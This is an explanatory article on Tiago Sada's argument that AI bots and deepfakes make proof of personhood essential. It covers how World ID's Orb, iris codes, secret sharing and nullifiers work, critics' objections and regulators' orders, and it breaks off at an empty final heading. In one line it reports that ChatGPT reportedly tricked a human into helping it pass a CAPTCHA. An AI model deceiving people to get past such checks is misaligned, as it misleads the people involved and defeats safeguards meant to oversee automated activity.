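# Tiago Sada's argument that AI bots and deepfakes make proof of human essential

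## Tiago Sada, World and how World ID works

Proof of human, which researchers usually call proof of personhood, is a check that a real person is behind an online account or action. Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, has argued since 2023 that AI makes such a check essential. He reasons that software can now produce fake people so cheaply and convincingly that a website cannot tell from an account's posts, or from a face on a video call, whether a real person is there. Tools for Humanity builds one such check, a credential called World ID. People get its strongest form by letting a machine photograph their eyes.

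Sada told theCUBE, a technology video channel, in late 2025 that he came to the United States from Mexico to study robotics engineering and left halfway through to start a financial-technology company in Latin America. The company went through Y Combinator, the Californian start-up programme, where Sada met Sam Altman in 2017. It was Flinto, a financial-services app that the scooter-rental firm Grin later bought, according to Blockworks' conference biography *Tiago Sada*. Sada was about to found another company when he ran into Altman and Alex Blania, who told him about their project. He was its head of product by 2023 and later became chief product officer, the title he still held in October 2026.

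Altman, better known as the head of OpenAI, and Blania had started Tools for Humanity in 2019, betting that AI would arrive much sooner than most people expected. The project launched in July 2023 as Worldcoin. It gave a World ID to anyone who let its scanning device, the Orb, photograph their irises, and outside the United States it also gave them some of its own cryptocurrency. It usually promised 20 tokens, then worth about $40, as Abrams (2023) reported that week in *Worldcoin's Head of Product*. Biometric Update's *We need more orbs lots more orbs* covered the project's change of name to World in October 2024. The project still gets part of its money from the cryptocurrency. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reported a sale in July 2026 to fund the expansion of World ID.

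Sada's employer, World, would benefit if he is right. Apps will pay World a fee to prove that their users are human, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. Sada told theCUBE that every app and website will eventually rely on proof of human, which would make all of them potential customers. That does not make his argument wrong, but he has an interest in reporting that rival checks fail, because World sells a replacement.

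### Four claims that a check might make

"Is there a real person here?" sounds like a single question. A check might in fact establish any of four things:

- this is a human;
- this human is unique, meaning that the same person has not already signed up under another account;
- this is a particular named person;
- this person approved this action.

A CAPTCHA puzzle, such as picking out traffic lights, aims only to show that a human is present, and one person can solve a thousand of them. A passport check gives a name but does not show that the passport's owner agreed to a payment, since someone else, or a piece of software, may be using the account. Establishing uniqueness does not require a name, because a system can check whether someone has enrolled before without identifying them.

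World's products touch all four claims, and its marketing sometimes shifts from one to another. Sada told Axios that World ID works more like a replacement for CAPTCHAs than like a traditional identity system (*Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, April 2026). Yet according to Nusca's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026), the blue badge that World ID users can show on Zoom calls is meant to signal both that they are human and that they are who they claim to be. DocuSign's trial concerns approval, since it tests whether a real person is behind a digital signature.

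World ID stands out for its claim to verify that each user is a different person. Sada stressed this before the launch. In an interview with Guzman (2023), *How Worldcoin Is Solving Digital Identity*, he asked how anyone could tell whether 20,000 accounts belonged to 20,000 people or to "just like one dude with 20,000 bots running". Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many to gain influence or goods. It can swing an online poll or buy up tickets before fans can. Even a perfect test for being human would not prevent it, because the person running the bots could pass the test once for each account. The website also has to check whether the same person has passed before.

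### The phone and the Orb

Enrolment starts on the phone, where an app compatible with World ID generates a long random number, the World ID secret, that never leaves the phone and that nobody else sees, according to Tools for Humanity's *Privacy Policy* (2026). Everything the person later proves to a website depends on knowing this number. The rest of enrolment establishes that a unique human holds it.

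The person then visits an Orb, typically in a shopping mall. A local operator rents or borrows the device and earns a small fee for each verification. The Orb photographs the face and eyes, and neural networks on the device check whether it is facing a living human or a photograph, screen or deepfake. The Orb also has thermal, infrared and 3D sensors, which Tools for Humanity lists among its defences against fraud. A separate security chip signs the results so that others can confirm where they came from. The Orb does all of this without sending the pictures to a server. Sada says the visit takes about 30 seconds.

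Next the Orb turns the eye images into an iris code, a string of binary digits that records the texture of the iris. In the system that *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) describes, the code has 12,800 digits, and a second string, the mask, marks the unreliable ones, which the comparison should ignore. Two photographs of the same eye never give identical codes, so the system looks for codes that are close. It measures their distance as

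*d* = (usable positions where the two codes differ) ÷ (all usable positions).

Codes from unrelated eyes disagree at roughly half of the positions, as two series of coin tosses would, while codes from the same eye disagree at far fewer. If *d* falls below a set threshold for any code already in the database, the person has enrolled before. The system repeats the comparison for 31 slightly rotated versions of the new code so that it doesn't miss a match because the person's head was tilted.

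World prefers irises because its database is so large. A phone's face unlock compares one face with one stored template, so an error rate of one in a million is excellent. A uniqueness check compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. With 18 million people enrolled, the same error rate would produce about 18 false matches for each new person scanned by an Orb. Sada told Guzman that the iris has enough entropy, or random variation between people, to distinguish as many as ten billion of them, and the company maintains that faces and fingerprints do not.

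### Comparing codes that nobody can read

A central list of iris codes would be a target for thieves, and people whose codes were stolen could not change their eyes. Since 2024, World's answer to this risk has been multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result from pieces of data that none of them can read alone. Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes* reported that the project deleted its older iris codes when it made the change.

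The underlying technique is secret sharing. Someone hiding the number 7, for example, could choose two random numbers below 100, say 52 and 81, and add a third, 74, so that the last two digits of the sum (207) give back 7. Each number goes to a different party. Any two parties together learn nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has a third number that would fit. But the parties can still do arithmetic. If they hold shares of two secrets, each adds its own two shares, and the results are shares of the sum. World's protocol is more elaborate, because measuring the distance between two codes also takes multiplication, but it uses the same property. Since the splitting is random, a person who enrolled twice would produce completely different shares each time, and only the joint computation would reveal the match.

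The shares go to computers run by outside organisations. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* lists the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and a centre at UC Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs one of the computers. In a later account, in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, World counts three participants. The network outputs only whether the new code matches an old one. By the company's figures it makes 50 million comparisons a second, so a search through 18 million people would take well under a second, or about eleven seconds if each of the 31 rotations counts separately.

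Sada told theCUBE that, ideally, such a system would be one where "you don't have to trust anyone". The comparison does not meet that standard. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) point out in *BioBind*, an outside analysis of how to link biometric checks to credentials, that World's published protocol assumes that participants follow the rules and that a majority do not collude. If most of them pooled their shares, the guarantee would no longer hold. Spreading the shares among universities on different continents makes that less likely, which is a reason to trust the operators, but that trust is still necessary.

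Wang and colleagues raise a second difficulty, about timing. If one person opens two enrolment sessions at once, both searches can run before the database contains that person. Both correctly find no match, and the system issues two credentials. They reproduced this failure in a model of a different system. They could not tell from the documents they inspected whether World's protocol prevents it, and they did not audit the working network.

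The Orb holds the data only in temporary memory. When it has finished, it encrypts the images, the iris code and the shares, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copy. The readable pictures therefore stay with that person, unless they choose to donate them to train the company's models. The outside organisations keep the shares for as long as new people need checking against them. Tools for Humanity regards the shares as anonymous. Several regulators have objected to how the project handles data.

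### What an app sees

After a successful check, World adds a hash of the person's secret number to a public list. A hash is a scrambled version of a number that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so the list reveals neither the number nor its owner.

When an app asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is "I know the secret behind one of the hashes on this list", and the app does not learn which hash. Sada has compared the Orb to an official who stamps a passport. The holder later shows that the stamp is there, and the stamp carries no name or biometric data.

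Anonymity of this kind would seem to let the Sybil attacker back in, since an app that cannot tell users apart cannot notice the same one returning. World ID deals with this by having the phone compute an extra number, called a nullifier, from the secret and the action in question:

nullifier = hash(secret, action).

If someone tries to claim the same free trial twice, both attempts produce the same nullifier, and the app rejects the second. Different actions produce different nullifiers, so two companies can't match a person's records by comparing them. In April 2026, World ID 4.0 made nullifiers single-use and replaced the credential tied to one device with an account that works on several devices and can be recovered if one is lost, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*.

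The privacy protection covers little beyond World ID itself. Tools for Humanity concedes in its policy that companies can still recognise a visitor by the usual means, such as cookies or a login email. The company's own apps also collect the phone's IP address, model, operating system and list of installed apps, and it keeps some of this data for up to two years.

A valid proof shows that somebody is using a phone that holds a verified secret, but not that the user is the person who was verified. To check this, World offers face authentication, which compares a new selfie with the signed Orb photographs entirely on the phone. Apps need this extra step if they must confirm that the verified person, and not someone else using the phone, approved an action.

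### Three levels

People can now get a World ID without visiting an Orb. World ID has three levels, and each app decides which one it requires. A selfie provides low assurance, a government document provides medium assurance, and an Orb scan provides high assurance. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, World has called the credentials for these levels Proof of Presence, Proof of Attributes and Proof of Human since October 2026, and only Proof of Human requires an Orb.

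The selfie check gives the least assurance because it runs on the phone of the person being checked. Wang and colleagues, in their own design, assume that a user's phone may alter or replace anything that passes through it. A cheater can try to feed the phone a synthetic face, and the phone lacks the Orb's thermal and infrared sensors.

When a user presents a government document, the app checks that it is valid and that its photograph matches the user's face. The user can then prove their age or nationality without giving their name. But documents do not match people one to one. Someone with two nationalities can hold two genuine passports, and many people have no document that a phone can read. Documents can also be forged, which Sada cites as one of his reasons for preferring the Orb.

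Worldcoin's *Proof of Personhood*, World's older guidance for developers, sensibly recommends the least demanding check for which a fake identity costs more than it earns. A weak check is enough when the reward is a few cents, but not for a $250 promotion, where anyone who can fake an identity for $10 makes $240 each time. The rule also implies that an adequate check can become inadequate as AI makes identities cheaper to fake.

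The strongest level helps an app only if its users have completed it. In late 2025 Sada spoke of nearly 40 million people on the network, but fewer than 20 million of them had visited an Orb. By April 2026 the company counted about 18 million Orb-verified people in 160 countries, up from 12 million a year before, according to UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?*. They had used their credentials 150 million times, or about eight times each. The original goal was a billion people, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), published when the company began laying off staff that June. At six million people a year, reaching that goal would take more than 160 years. Only about 1.1 million of the verified people were in North America, home to Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder and most of the other companies now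 trying World ID.

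## Sada's case for proof of human

Sada has made his case in interviews, a piece at a time. Put in order, the pieces form three premises and a conclusion:

1. The internet is changing from mostly people with a few bots to mostly bots with a few people. Sada said this in April 2026 in Pantera Capital's *How World ID Is Redefining Internet Identity*, a podcast from an American investment firm that specialises in blockchain.
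2. The change is not bad in itself, but bots can drown out people in places where it matters that someone is human. This comes from the same podcast, though some of Sada's examples date from November 2025.
3. The existing checks fail. Sada argued this in early 2024 to the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias, and more fully in theCUBE's *Tiago Sada, Tools for Humanity* (2025), which came out on 21 November.
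4. So every app and website will come to rely on proof of human as basic infrastructure, which must be private, open source and owned by no company. The prediction about every site dates from November 2025, and the three conditions from early 2024.

Pantera's host asked Sada for the strongest version of the argument and disputed none of it. Three months later, Pantera led the $52 million purchase of World's tokens that Dina reported. CriptoNoticias asked harder questions, but mostly about privacy and the token, so Sada has seldom had to defend each step of the argument.

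### A majority of bots

Sada's first premise is that very soon, "if not already", pretty much everything online will be AI-generated content or the activity of bots and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks for someone, such as booking a flight), as he told Pantera. He doesn't say whether he is counting accounts, traffic or posts, and AI's share could be different for each. If one person's shopping agent opens 500 pages to find a pair of shoes, software produces nearly all the traffic, but nobody has pretended to be someone else. Alex Blania predicts in Sourcery's *Inside Sam Altman's "Proof of Human" Co. 'Tools for Humanity'* that "99.9% of internet traffic will be AI driven". That is a higher share than Sada's "majority", but it could come true without any AI posing as a person.

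The rest of the argument hardly depends on the ratio of bots to humans. One deepfaked executive on a video call is enough to steal a wire transfer, however many humans are online. The second premise requires that fakes be cheap to make and convincing in particular settings, which could be true even if bots were a small minority overall.

Premise 1 resembles the dead internet theory, the claim that bots produce most online activity. Fortune (2025) describes the original version as a conspiracy theory in which an algorithm runs the bots and will eventually control the population. Others accept the claim about bots without the conspiracy. Alexis Ohanian, who co-founded Reddit, said in October 2025 that "so much of the internet is now just dead", and according to Fortune, Altman had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier.

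Sada does not appear to have used the phrase "dead internet" in his interviews, and he does not allege a plot. The bots he complains about belong to scalpers, fraudsters and people trying to sway opinion, all of whom have ordinary motives. He also welcomes useful bots. He told Pantera that bots and agents are "amazing" and will make new things possible. Unlike believers in the dead internet, who see a web full of bots as a disaster in itself, he thinks such a web could work well as long as people can still find each other and can tell whom a bot is working for.

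### Where it matters that someone is human

Sada's examples of the harm come from very different parts of the internet and call for different checks. The table lists each of his complaints with what a check would have to establish.

| Setting | What Sada says goes wrong | What a check must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public debate | Someone uses fake opinions to manipulate readers | Each account belongs to a different person |
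| Dating | Fake profiles and deepfakes deceive users | The user is the person in the photographs |
| Bank accounts | Fraudsters open accounts with invented or stolen identities | The customer is a particular named person |
| Wire transfers | A deepfake impersonates someone involved in a large payment | A particular person approved this payment |
| Ticket sales | Scalpers' bots take the tickets and fans pay 5 to 10 times the price | Each buyer is a different person |
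| Polls | Someone manipulates the result | Each response comes from a different person |

World ID's distinctive feature, uniqueness, addresses the complaints about debate, tickets and polls but does much less for the others. On Tinder, for example, a real and unique human can still upload someone else's photographs, and Tinder has to run a separate check comparing the user's face with the pictures to rule that out. Sada nevertheless told Pantera that a user who sees the human badge on a profile need not worry about "getting catfished", meaning lured by someone with a false identity. He did distinguish being human from being who you claim to be when he turned to Zoom, where World's new tool is supposed to show both.

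He describes the most pressure in banking. He told theCUBE that financial-technology firms are "getting defrauded left and right". According to the summary of Harvey Nash's *The Truth About Digital Trust* (2026), an April podcast with Sada, bots are forcing digital banks to consider opening physical branches. Branch staff could see customers in person, which is roughly what the Orb does in a shopping mall. But a bank also needs a customer's name, which an anonymous proof of uniqueness doesn't supply.

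Elections are missing from the table because Sada seems to have said nothing directly about them. He came closest in his worry about manipulated debate and in telling theCUBE that a pilot with the government of Taiwan would use World ID to protect polls. His colleague Tawanda Mahere, a director of product at World ID, gave Pantera a more political example of one person using ten thousand accounts to make a partisan post look popular. In *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?*, Bateman and Pickles (2026) instead asked whether having to prove one's identity online would erode democracy. Pickles is the company's chief policy officer. Official elections also need World ID less, since an electoral roll already limits each citizen to one vote.

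### Ruling out the other checks

When theCUBE's interviewer asked how the company had arrived at the Orb, Sada said that nobody wakes up wanting to build a new device and spread it all over the world, and that the team had first tried everything else it could think of. This argument by elimination works only if the list of alternatives is complete and each was rejected for sound reasons.

Sada first rules out **CAPTCHAs, email and phone numbers**, which he says AI now cheats easily. This is the least controversial part of his elimination. Guzman mentioned in May 2023 that ChatGPT had reportedly tricked a human into helping it pass a CAPTCHA, although he still thought the puzzles worked in some cases. Email and phone checks were already weak before AI because one person can hold many addresses and numbers.

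Sada has three objections to using **identity documents** as proof of human. The first is that too few people have them. He told CriptoNoticias that more than half of the world's people have no ID. By November 2025 he was saying that more than half have no ID "that can be digitally verified", which is a more careful claim, because many people have an ID that a phone cannot read. His second objection is privacy, since a company that checks a document usually sees the name, photograph and date of birth, and often the address. The third is forgery. He said that when he ran his own financial firm, an applicant could print a picture of an ID from Google Images, stick it on cardboard and pass most providers' checks. Now a fraudster can generate a convincing card and use a deepfake of the matching face.

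The second and third objections apply mainly to the usual method, in which a customer photographs a card and sends the picture to a company. World's own document check can keep the name hidden, so checking documents is compatible with privacy. A forger with an image generator can copy the look of a passport but not the government's digital signature on its chip. Coverage is a better reason for looking beyond documents. Another, which Sada did not raise with theCUBE, is that dual nationals can have two passports.

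**AI detectors**, programs that try to spot generated faces, voices or text, do not appear in Sada's list, but he called the contest with deepfake fraud a "cat and mouse game", and a little arithmetic supports him. Suppose a detector catches 99% of fakes and a fraudster makes 500 independent attempts. The chance that it catches all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, so the chance that at least one gets through is

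1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or about 99%. To bring that down to 1%, the detector would have to catch about 99.998% of fakes.

Real attempts are not independent. A detector that spots a flaw in one fake may spot it in all 500, while a fraudster who can test fakes in private will submit only the ones that pass. On average five of the 500 fakes get through, which is enough to steal a wire transfer but would barely affect a poll of 10,000 people. The detector fails when one success earns more than all the failed attempts cost, or when attempts cost so little that the fraudster can make 500,000 of them.

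Sada's only mention of people vouching for one another was to theCUBE, where he said the team had considered "mathematical models where people endorse each other" but gave no reason for rejecting them. Such systems start from some trusted members and treat newcomers as real if enough existing members vouch for them. Fake accounts can vouch for each other endlessly, so the system has to look for clusters with few links to everyone else. Someone can get around this check by deceiving or paying enough genuine members to vouch for the fake accounts. This is a real weakness, but Sada would need to show that it is worse than the Orb's.

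His colleague Andy Wang, the company's head of network, discussed charging money as another alternative on the Pantera podcast. A restaurant could charge $10 for a reservation to deter bots. But a scalper who can resell the table for more will pay, while Wang himself would not, so the fee may drive away real diners instead of scalpers.

That leaves **biometrics**, which Sada calls "the fundamental answer". He told theCUBE that governments and companies like Apple had reached the same conclusion. But five months later, in TechRadar's *The face thing is probably going to break*, he said that Apple's Face ID is good for authentication, which means recognising a returning user, "but not for verification". Mahere explained to Pantera that this is because one person with a thousand phones can pass Face ID on all of them. Sada also expects AI or a good mask to defeat face recognition eventually.

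### How good the iris has to be

If faces won't do, the argument needs a body part that can tell each newcomer from everyone already enrolled. Sada's candidate is the iris, with its supposed capacity to distinguish ten billion people. What matters in practice is the false-match rate, the chance that the system mistakes two different people for the same one. As long as the result is small, the share of newcomers whom the system wrongly rejects is roughly

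people enrolled × false-match rate.

With 18 million people enrolled and a false-match rate of one in a billion per comparison, the system would turn away 1.8% of honest newcomers, or about one in 55, as already enrolled. At 8 billion people, the same rate would produce eight false matches per newcomer, and hardly anyone could join. Serving the whole world would require a rate near one in a trillion, which would reduce rejections to 0.8% for the last people to enrol. Even then, the system would have wrongly turned away about 32 million people by the time everyone had tried to join.

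World can lower the false-match rate by requiring a closer resemblance before it declares a match, but it will then miss more people who are enrolling twice. Sada's claim about ten billion people doesn't establish whether both errors can be small enough at once, and Guzman's article gives no measured rate. The iris clearly has an advantage over a check with an error rate of one in a million, but it would take measurements to show whether it is good enough for everyone on earth.

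The Orb also has a second job besides checking uniqueness. Sada told CriptoNoticias that anyone could extract a person's iris from a photograph on Instagram, and that the Orb matters because it stops people from cheating. If so, the system's security depends on the Orb's ability to tell a living eye from a copied or invented one. That makes the Orb a detector, so the arithmetic of 500 attempts applies to it too. Its sensors capture more than a phone camera does, and each attempt requires a trip to a device in a public place, which makes 500 attempts much harder than 500 uploads. These are good reasons to expect the Orb to hold out longer than a selfie check, though it remains part of the same cat-and-mouse game.

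Blania makes a more modest claim for the Orb in Bankless' *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?* (2025). He says that "we're not like Orb maxis" and that the company will add anything that works as proof of human to World ID. But he still thinks the Orb is the only option if the system has to reach huge numbers of people, include those without documents and withstand increasingly powerful AI.

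### From a useful check to basic infrastructure

Sada's conclusion is much broader than his examples. He told theCUBE that "every single app and website" will have to use proof of human one way or another, perhaps with the browser doing it in the background. His reason is that most things people need online require trust. But a weather site or an online dictionary can serve a bot without harming anybody, and a shop mainly needs to know that the payment is good. His premises support proof of human in the kinds of places he lists, of which there are many, but not on every website.

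In April 2026 he also told TechRadar that verification "should be optional". Tinder, for example, gives verified users five extra boosts, which make a profile more visible, but doesn't require anyone to verify. The two statements are compatible if every site offers the check and none requires it. But an optional check is a weaker defence, because bots can remain among the unverified accounts, where an honest person without a World ID looks just like a bot. A concert promoter who reserves some tickets for verified humans protects only those tickets. To protect all of them, the promoter would have to make verification mandatory for fans.

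The three conditions in the conclusion matter more as the check spreads, because whoever controls a credential that every site relies on could track people across the internet or shut them out of it. Sada told CoinDesk in 2024 that the future of digital identity would be privacy-preserving, open source and decentralised. He told CriptoNoticias that the system should be a protocol belonging to its users, and he compared Worldcoin to a member-owned cooperative. He said that when apps pay for verifications, the money will go to the protocol. He explained to Abrams in 2023 that people should look twice at a company that promises not to be evil, and said, "We believe in not being able to be evil."

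These are sensible requirements for any such system, and one from a government or a rival company that met all three would satisfy the argument just as well as World's would.

### Agents with a person behind them

Sada welcomes useful bots, so he needs a check that does more than keep software out. World's answer is agent delegation, which lets an AI agent show that it acts for a verified person. It works like a digital power of attorney, in that the person who authorised the agent remains responsible for what it does. Sada introduced the product, Agent Kit, to TechRadar as a way to verify that agents are working for a real human, and his colleagues explained the details to Pantera.

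Andy Wang's example is Exa, a company that sells search tools to software developers. A developer's coding agent may choose the tool, and if Exa makes the agent open an account, it may pick a competitor. If Exa gives every agent a free trial, somebody will send thousands of agents. With delegation, Exa could see that a thousand agents belong to one person, without knowing that person's name, and make them share one free allowance. If they misbehave, Exa can restrict that person without affecting anyone else's agents.

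Mahere described how a person could limit an agent's authority. Someone sends an agent to book flights and allows it to spend up to $1,000. If it finds a more expensive ticket, it must get the person's approval, and World ID then checks that a human is approving the purchase and that this is the same human who sent the agent. This check is essential because delegation shows that a person stands behind the agent in general, but not that they agreed to this particular ticket. The airline also benefits, because the customer can't easily claim later that the agent "went rogue" and demand a refund.

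Delegation fits the first premise well. If most activity online is going to come from software, a rule that blocks all bots will also block a site's customers. But delegation changes what proof of human can guarantee. If a verified person lets an agent write their posts, readers still know that somebody answers for the account and can't use ten thousand others to speak. They no longer know that a human wrote the posts, which is what many people in a public debate wanted the badge to show.

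### From the global economy to deepfake calls

In May 2023 Sada introduced the project differently. "The mission of Worldcoin is to give everyone access to the global economy," he told Guzman, and he hoped it would become the largest financial and identity network for real humans. AI was already part of the pitch, though secondary to finance. Sada asked Guzman how to decentralise control of very advanced AI systems, and that same month CoinDesk described the project's first app as part crypto wallet and part "passport for the AI era".

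The token was still central in early 2024. Sada told CriptoNoticias that more than 75% of the tokens would go to the public and 25% would stay with the team and investors. If bitcoin had begun by giving one coin to every person, he argued, the wealth would have spread more fairly and many more people would use bitcoin today. Proof of human was therefore partly a way to hand out money, because without a uniqueness check, most of the coins in such a giveaway would go to whoever opened the most accounts.

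For a while, Sada then discussed the two themes together. In August 2025 he talked about AI identity verification and global crypto adoption on Raoul Pal: The Journey Man's *How World Network Wants to Change the World*, and that November he told theCUBE that a world with AI needs both proof of human and "a global financial layer for the internet". By April 2026 proof of human had taken priority over finance. Sada talked to Pantera, a crypto investor, about agents, deepfakes on Zoom calls, dating and concert tickets, and never mentioned the token.

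Sada told Pantera that for years his company had to persuade people first that AI would happen and then that it would matter. He said that since December 2025, when a wave of new models came out, "no company and no consumer questions the problem anymore".

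## The critics' case and Sada's replies

Many of World's critics accept that bots are a problem. Molly White, who writes about the cryptocurrency industry's failures, agreed in July 2023 that stopping bots mattered more as they became more convincing. In Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, she objected to the company that proposed to stop them. Most of the other critics also target World or Sam Altman rather than Sada by name, though he has answered several of their objections in interviews. The exception is criticism over a concert partnership that Sada announced in April 2026 but that did not exist.

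### A purpose that keeps changing

White counted three purposes for the project in four years. In 2019, its main purpose seemed to be redistributing wealth. During the cryptocurrency boom, the aim was to bring new users to crypto and stop them from posing as several people. Once AI became fashionable and Altman became the best-known figure in the field, the purpose became telling humans from machines. White suggested checking back in a month or two to see whether it had changed again.

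Sada's interviews support part of this, since he went from talking about "access to the global economy" in 2023 to talking about bots and deepfakes in 2026. But he told CriptoNoticias in early 2024 that the team had begun working four years earlier on how to verify privately that someone is a person. These accounts can both be true, because a coin giveaway and an online poll each need a check that nobody takes part twice, so the company could build one tool and keep finding new uses for it.

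White's stronger point was that nobody can judge such a system without knowing what it is for. A project for distributing digital collectibles fairly raises different questions from one that hopes to run elections or pay a universal basic income. Someone the check wrongly rejects would miss a few coins in a giveaway, but might be unable to pay rent if the check controlled welfare payments. Sada's prediction that every app and website will use proof of human includes both kinds of use. He does not appear to have said which uses justify photographing someone's eyes, and World leaves that choice to each app.

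### Altman on both sides

White wrote of Altman, "He is selling the antidote to the poison he is, coincidentally, also selling." Birchall (2026) made the same charge three years later in *How to save the internet*. By then Altman was chief executive of OpenAI and chairman of Tools for Humanity, and OpenAI had just released an image generator that produced far more convincing pictures than early models. Each such release gives companies another reason to buy a proof-of-human check like World's.

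This is a weak argument against proof of human itself, because fraudsters would still have other companies' models if OpenAI closed. It is a better argument about incentives. If OpenAI made its images easier to recognise, or made it harder for its agents to open accounts in bulk, there would be less demand for World's product. OpenAI could also favour World ID over a rival credential. Altman's two jobs give him a reason to let one company's interests affect the other's decisions, though White and Birchall don't show that he has done so.

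CriptoNoticias asked Sada whether Tools for Humanity planned to link its token to ChatGPT or to Sora, OpenAI's video generator. He said no, but added that the company worked with OpenAI a lot, including on standards for proof of human, as it did with other AI companies. His answer doesn't address Altman's incentives, which he seems not to have discussed elsewhere. When asked whether it was embarrassing that two backers, the crypto exchange FTX and the investment firm Three Arrows Capital, had collapsed, he instead praised the quality of the project's community and listed countries he had visited.

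In 2023 White called it a "questionable idea" that highly sophisticated AI was just around the corner, but Sada and Altman turned out to be right on that point.

### Why a scrambled eye may still be biometric data

Birchall recalls that Edward Snowden, who exposed American mass surveillance in 2013, replied to Altman's first public announcement of the project with "Don't catalogue eyeballs". Snowden argued that deleting the photographs achieves little if the project keeps codes that will match future scans of the same eyes.

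Sada, by contrast, told CriptoNoticias that scanning an iris is not a privacy risk, because anyone can already get a person's iris from an Instagram photo, and that the scan could reveal nothing sensitive. He called the project more private than Facebook, Google or TikTok. White had heard the project's backers make a similar argument, that people walk around all day with their eyes open in front of cameras.

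But if irises are that easy to copy, a searchable list of iris codes becomes more dangerous. Anyone with access to it could take a stranger's picture from the web, compute the code and find out whether that stranger had enrolled. Citation Needed also reported that Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wondered whether the codes might reveal a person's sex, ethnicity or medical conditions.

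Sada told the same interviewer that hackers had nothing to steal because the information "isn't stored". The question was about the Orb's memory, and his answer matches the company's account of how the Orb works. But at the time, the project kept iris codes elsewhere so that it could recognise repeat sign-ups. It deleted those codes later in 2024, when it began splitting the data among several organisations.

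Even split data may legally count as biometric data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical characteristics and "allow or confirm" their unique identification. Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) applied this definition to World in its *Advertencia* (2026), a formal warning to Tools for Humanity. The physical characteristic is the iris, the technical processing happens in the Orb, and the result is the iris code, which the company uses to confirm that a person is unique and has not registered before. The agency concluded that the company "could" be processing biometric data.

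Tools for Humanity replies that the stricter rules for biometric data don't apply because it does not aim to identify anyone, and that the data are anonymous once they leave the Orb. The reply has some merit, because an operator who holds one share cannot tell whose it is. But the law also covers the moments before the split, when the Orb has the whole iris code. And to check for uniqueness, the system must be able to use the shares together to tell whether a newcomer has enrolled before, which means picking that person out from 18 million others without knowing their name.

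The agency also doubted that people fully control their data. Tools for Humanity says the data stay on "your device", but in practice people can reach them only through the company's app. The agency noted that recognising one person on their own device is often less intrusive than identifying someone among many, which tends to need a much stronger justification. Sada prefers the Orb to Face ID because the Orb can identify someone among many, but that ability also makes it harder to justify in law.

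The company must also show that no equally effective method would intrude less, and it must consider methods that use no biometrics. Sada made that argument briefly to theCUBE when he ruled out documents, phone numbers and people vouching for one another. The GDPR requires the argument in writing, and the agency found that the company's assessments did not settle whether a less intrusive method would be equally effective.

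### What regulators ordered

In the same early-2024 interview, Sada said no country had banned Worldcoin or asked it to leave. He told CriptoNoticias that four cases then open in Spain came from people with doubts about the project, and that governments relax once they investigate and see how private it is.

On 6 March 2024 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting and processing personal data in Spain, and to block the data it already had, for up to three months. According to the AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024), people had complained that the company told them too little, collected data from minors and prevented them from withdrawing consent. The order, the AEPD's *Acuerdo de adopción de medida provisional*, describes large-scale processing, especially of minors' data.

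Sada told CriptoNoticias that the project did not admit minors at all. He said users had to declare in the app that they were adults, signs at the Orbs gave the minimum age as 18, and operators asked people to confirm their age. He said this was more than a bar would do. By his description, however, the operators did not check identity cards, which bar staff can ask to see.

The company sued. Blockworks' *Worldcoin wants to pursue legal action against Spain over data block* reports its complaint that Spain had bypassed the normal European process, in which the Bavarian authority takes the lead because the company's European headquarters is in Germany. Spain's National Court backed the ban. AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* records the court's finding that the public interest in data protection outweighed the company's interest. The company added age checks, gave people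 a way to delete their iris codes and agreed to keep its Spanish operation closed.

In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told Spain's data protection agency that it would reopen in Barcelona the following month, offering perks such as digital subscriptions instead of tokens. The agency warned the company on 13 February. The warning was not a fine, a ban or a finding that the company had broken the law, as PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026) notes. But it still delayed the opening, and three days later the agency announced that the relaunch was on hold, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

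The Orbs kept running in Germany during the Bavarian authority's audit. Biometric Update reported in *Worldcoin calls truce with AEPD ahead of GDPR compliance decision* that a result was expected by mid-July 2024, but the authority did not decide until that December. It ordered the company to offer a GDPR-compliant deletion procedure, obtain explicit consent for certain steps and delete some of the data it had previously collected. The company appealed. In June 2026 Birchall reported that Orbs were operating in high streets and shopping centres in Germany and the United Kingdom.

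Kenya is the hardest case for Sada's claim about bans. Its government suspended Worldcoin's enrolments in August 2023, and the suspension was still in force when he made the claim about half a year later. He may have been distinguishing a suspension from a ban, but Kenyans could not enrol either way. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the company had collected biometric data unlawfully because it had not done a proper impact assessment and had used cryptocurrency to induce consent. The court ordered the company to delete the data.

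In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority banned the company from paying people for iris scans, saying the money could interfere with free consent, especially for people in need. It upheld the ban that March.

The regulators issued these orders mostly over concerns about consent, deletion and children, which better cryptography would not address. None of the orders followed a theft of iris data.

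### Payment and pressure

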